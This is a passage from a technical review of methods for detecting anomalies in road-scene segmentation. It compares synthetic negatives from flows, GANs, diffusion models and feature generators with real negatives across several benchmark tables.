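Sampling from a coupling flow also adds time to training. DenseFlow-74-10 takes 0.96 seconds to generate 128 images of CIFAR-10 size, which have slightly fewer pixels in total than 12 average patches. At the same speed per pixel, it would need about 10 hours of sampling for all of joint training. NFlowJS uses DenseFlow-25-6, which has about a third as many steps and might need 3.5 hours. These estimates and the one for autoregressive models leave out the time to compute the gradient through the sampler.

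Even a fivefold speed-up would therefore leave an autoregressive generator several times slower than the flow. A distilled one-pass sampler would remove the delay, but its samples would no longer follow the density learned by maximum likelihood, so the coverage argument would not necessarily apply to them.

### Tests of different generators

Grcić and colleagues compared three sources of synthetic negatives on the validation images of the two SegmentMeIfYouCan road benchmarks. One source, a Gaussian mixture, generates feature vectors for the classifier's last layer instead of images. All values are percentages.

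| Generator | AnomalyTrack AP | AnomalyTrack FPR95 | ObstacleTrack AP | ObstacleTrack FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture (features) | 56.7 | 28.0 | 81.8 | 3.9 |
| GAN (images) | 56.1 | 26.1 | 80.8 | 3.6 |
| Flow (images) | 61.4 | 21.7 | 94.9 | 0.1 |

The flow's lead did not come from pre-training, since its figures are identical to those from the test in which only the classifier was pre-trained.

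Replacing DenseFlow with Real NVP made detection worse, although Grcić and colleagues don't report by how much. DenseFlow fits images much more closely, so better density models may produce better negatives. That would favour autoregressive models too, if they sampled fast enough.

Grcić and Šegvić ran a broader comparison with a different detector, DenseHybrid, on four validation sets. Fishyscapes Static consists of ordinary street scenes with objects pasted in, and ADE20K consists of labelled photographs of everyday scenes. The table gives AP in per cent.

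| Source of negatives | Lost & Found | Static | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 56.9 | 37.4 | 70.5 | 3.5 | 42.1 |
| Jointly trained GAN | 60.9 | 38.8 | 72.8 | 44.9 | 54.4 |
| Adversarially altered patches | 44.5 | 36.8 | 78.9 | 62.2 | 55.6 |
| Crops of training images | 64.3 | 36.2 | 77.2 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| Jointly trained flow | 60.2 | 46.0 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 67.5 |
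| ADE20K, crops | 62.1 | 47.7 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| ADE20K, separate objects | 63.7 | 68.4 | 76.2 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

The flow has the best average of the synthetic sources, but much of its lead comes from ObstacleTrack. On the other three sets, the flow averages 61.3% and the GAN averages 57.5%. Crops of ordinary training images pasted in the wrong place, which need no generator, average 59.2%.

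The last two rows suggest that part of the advantage of real negatives comes from their outlines. The flow's rectangular patches did slightly better than crops of real photographs, while objects cut out of the same photographs did better than both.

### Real and synthetic negatives

Synthetic negatives are most useful where no suitable real ones exist. Grcić and colleagues tested NFlowJS on WD-Pascal, a set of road scenes with objects pasted at random positions, and on aerial photographs of Brasília. For the aerial test, they removed boats and harbours from the training data and used them as the outliers. The real negatives in both tests came from ADE20K.

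| Negatives | WD-Pascal AP | WD-Pascal FPR95 | Aerial AP | Aerial FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 48.8 | 35.1 | 13.5 |
| Real | 34.9 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 12.5 |
| GAN | – | – | 31.7 | 9.2 |
| Flow (NFlowJS) | 30.2 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 8.8 |

On WD-Pascal, the real negatives gave an AP 4.7 points higher than NFlowJS, but also more false alarms. The difference in AP is modest given the standard deviations between runs, which were 6.8 points for the real negatives and 4.1 for NFlowJS. The detectors also differ in how they use the negatives: the one with the higher AP learns a separate output for outliers, whereas NFlowJS makes the class predictions uncertain.

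The aerial comparison is cleaner because the two detectors use the same loss and score and differ only in their negatives. Replacing ADE20K objects with generated patches raised AP from 38.4% to 44.1%. Grcić and colleagues attribute this to perspective, since ADE20K objects do not look as if they were photographed from the air. The generated patches look like lakes and forests, so they at least share the style of the inliers. However, the test set has only 184 images and two kinds of outlier, so the result is weak evidence about other aerial outliers.

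### Generating negatives in advance

Sampling speed matters less if the generator does not need to learn from the classifier, because a program can then generate and store the negatives before training. It can use large batches and several graphics cards, and later experiments can reuse the stored samples.

Joint training in NFlowJS uses about 378,000 patches, which would take up about 15 gigabytes uncompressed. An autoregressive model generating them in batches of 256 would need about 20 million sequential calls, or 5.5 hours at 1 millisecond per call. A call on such a large batch may well take longer, perhaps 10 milliseconds, for a total of 55 hours. A smaller set may be enough, since 50,000 web images worked almost as well as the full collection in the outlier exposure experiments. Generating 50,000 patches would take about 44 minutes at 1 millisecond per call and just over seven hours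 at 10 milliseconds.

The drawback is that nothing pushes stored samples towards the edge of the data, so more of them will look like ordinary road. The program could keep only the samples that the classifier labels with low confidence, or replace the stored samples occasionally, but selection is limited to what the generator already produces.

How much this drawback matters depends on how much the classifier's gradient contributes. Grcić and Šegvić use that gradient, training their flow with the same two losses as NFlowJS: the negative log-likelihood of real crops and the Jensen–Shannon divergence on generated patches.

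Grcić and Šegvić also tried replacing the divergence with a term that rewarded the flow for patches that the detector could easily distinguish from inliers. On Lost & Found, this lowered AP from 60.2% to 46.1% and raised FPR95 from 7.9% to 12.4%. On Static, AP fell from 52.1% to 41.8%. They suspect that a flow can satisfy this term too easily, whereas making a classifier assign equal probability to 19 classes is harder and more informative for training.

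This test shows that the kind of signal from the detector matters, but not that the flow needs such a signal, because neither version relied on likelihood alone. Without that comparison, it remains an assumption that joint training is necessary and that autoregressive models should be excluded because they sample slowly.

### Stored samples from a diffusion model

Grcić and Šegvić tested one set of ready-made synthetic negatives. They generated 10,800 pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, using the prompt "A photograph of" followed by the name of an ADE20K class. They then trained DenseHybrid on these pictures without passing gradients to the diffusion model.

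| Source of negatives | Lost & Found | Static | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 70.4 | 57.9 | 76.8 | 49.3 | 63.6 |
| Jointly trained flow | 60.2 | 46.0 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 67.5 |

Training with the diffusion images worked much better than training with the flow's patches on both Fishyscapes sets, but much worse on ObstacleTrack. Stored samples can therefore work well, even when the model needs many steps to generate each one.

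The comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training, because the two generators were trained on very different data. Grcić and Šegvić warn against a direct comparison, noting that Stable Diffusion was trained on about two billion web images. Using its images also reintroduces the bias that synthetic negatives should avoid. A model trained on images of dogs, boxes and toys can generate the same objects that a benchmark uses as outliers, while a flow trained only on street scenes cannot.

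### DenseHybrid with and without real negatives

DenseHybrid relies on negatives more heavily than NFlowJS does, because it uses them to train a density score as well as a classifier. It adds up the exponentials of the segmentation network's logits s_y at each pixel and treats the sum as an unnormalized density:

p̂(x) = Σ exp(s_y)

A separate output estimates the probability P(out | x) that the pixel belongs to an outlier. The detection score is

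score = ln P(out | x) − ln p̂(x)

and a high score marks an outlier. For example, a road pixel with logits of 10, 0 and 0 and an outlier probability of 0.01 scores −4.6 − 10.0 = −14.6. A pixel on an unknown object with logits of 3, 2 and 2 and an outlier probability of 0.4 scores −0.9 − 3.6 = −4.5.

Training an energy-based model normally requires sampling from it, because its normalizing constant Z is unknown. DenseHybrid avoids this with a single loss that raises the log-density of inliers and lowers that of negatives. Both log-densities contain −ln Z, so it cancels in their difference.

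The table compares the two versions on test data, with AP first and FPR95 second.

| Test | Synthetic negatives | Real negatives |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 51.5, 33.2 | 78.0, 9.8 |
| ObstacleTrack | 64.0, 0.6 | 87.1, 0.2 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 51.8, 11.5 | 43.9, 6.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 54.7, 15.5 | 72.3, 5.5 |
| StreetHazards | 19.7, 17.4 | 30.2, 13.0 |

DenseHybrid's AP on AnomalyTrack was 26.5 points lower with synthetic negatives than with real ones, a large gap, although Grcić and Šegvić describe the results as only slightly worse. With synthetic negatives, DenseHybrid also had a lower AP than NFlowJS on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tests. Real negatives alone gave the best result, and mixing in synthetic ones did not improve it.

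On the Lost & Found validation images, switching from real to synthetic negatives mainly hurt the output that estimates P(out | x). The AP of that output alone fell from 46.5% to 30.1%, while the density score's AP stayed at about 58%. On Static, however, the density score's AP fell from 58.0% to 44.6%.

Synthetic negatives did better than real ones in one test on everyday photographs, with 20 known object classes and 60 unknown ones. The overlap between predicted and true regions, which is lowered by both missed outliers and false alarms, was 16.3% with synthetic negatives and 14.7% with real negatives from ADE20K. Real negatives did better in a similar test with a different training set, with 41.0% overlap against 33.9%.

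### Generating features instead of images

A generator can also produce negatives in the feature space of the classifier, which avoids generating pixels. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for object detection. It models the features of known objects with Gaussian distributions and draws negatives from regions of low density. With PASCAL VOC photographs as inliers and COCO photographs as outliers, it reached an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.902 for outlier exposure with real images. Placing the negatives in the layer just before the output worked best.

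In *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023), Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues replace the Gaussian distributions with a flow. A flow can fit features that do not form Gaussian clusters, and it still provides a density for picking out unlikely samples.

Feature synthesis relaxes several of the demands of joint training. A feature vector has a fixed length, so patch size no longer matters, and a density threshold can replace the classifier in pushing negatives away from the data. Speed is also less of an objection to autoregressive models, because generating a 1,024-number feature vector would take 1,024 calls per batch instead of 13,456. Over the 31,500 steps of NFlowJS, these calls would take about 9 hours at 1 millisecond each. The network could also be much smaller than one for images.

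The evidence conflicts on whether features or images make better negatives. *VOS* reports that generating outlier images with a GAN was unstable, but it does not cover images from a flow. Grcić and colleagues found that images from a flow worked better than features from a Gaussian mixture. That comparison also changed the type of generator, so it does not show how features from a flow would compare with images from a flow.

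### Recent segmentation detectors

Newer detectors have greatly reduced the gap between synthetic and real negatives on AnomalyTrack. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, still train a flow jointly with the classifier, but they give the classifier an extra class for negatives instead of asking it to be uncertain about them. Their score, UNO, combines both signals:

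score = P(negative | x) − max P(known class | x)

Suppose an outlier that resembles the negatives has a negative-class probability of 0.8 and a highest known-class probability of 0.1. Its score is the difference, 0.7. An outlier unlike any negative might have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so it scores −0.1. A clear inlier with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95 scores −0.93, below both. The second outlier scores higher than the inlier mainly because the classifier assigns a low probability to every known class, so the detector does not depend entirely on how well the negatives represent the outlier.

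For segmentation, UNO builds on a network that divides the image into regions and then classifies each region as a whole. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) lists UNO's results on SegmentMeIfYouCan beside those of other detectors. RbA uses a similar region-based network, and the version in the table trains without negatives.

| Detector | Negatives | AnomalyTrack AP, FPR95 | ObstacleTrack AP, FPR95 |
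|---|---|---|---|
| NFlowJS | synthetic | 56.9, 34.7 | 85.6, 0.4 |
| RbA | none | 86.1, 15.9 | 87.9, 3.3 |
| PixOOD, all classes | none | 86.0, 25.0 | 82.6, 0.5 |
| PixOOD, road and pavement | none | – | 88.9, 0.3 |
| UNO | synthetic | 96.1, 2.3 | 89.0, 0.6 |
| UNO | real | 96.3, 2.0 | 93.2, 0.2 |

With synthetic negatives, UNO loses 0.2 points of AP on AnomalyTrack and 4.2 on ObstacleTrack. Much of the large improvement over NFlowJS comes from the newer segmentation networks, since RbA gains 29 points on AnomalyTrack without any negatives. The table therefore doesn't show how much the flow contributes to UNO's result.

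Vojíř and colleagues reject training negatives because they think using any stand-in for outliers means assuming what outliers look like, which contradicts the idea of an anomaly. Their method, PixOOD, instead uses features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. For each small patch of the image, it combines a classifier's output with the distance to the nearest of up to 1,000 stored examples per class.

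Their strongest evidence comes from testing PixOOD on Indian roads after training it on Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes. On the road surface alone, PixOOD reached an AP of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 5.1%, while UNO with real negatives reached 66.3% and 90.8%. Over the whole image, however, UNO had the higher AP, 55.5% against 26.6% for the best version of PixOOD. RbA without negatives also did poorly on the road surface, with an AP of 62.4%, so negatives are probably not the main reason for UNO's decline there. The comparison did not include UNO with synthetic negatives.

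PixOOD is also slow at test time. It takes 1.2 to 4.7 seconds for an image of about two megapixels, depending on how finely it scores it, while NFlowJS takes about 54 milliseconds on a different graphics card.
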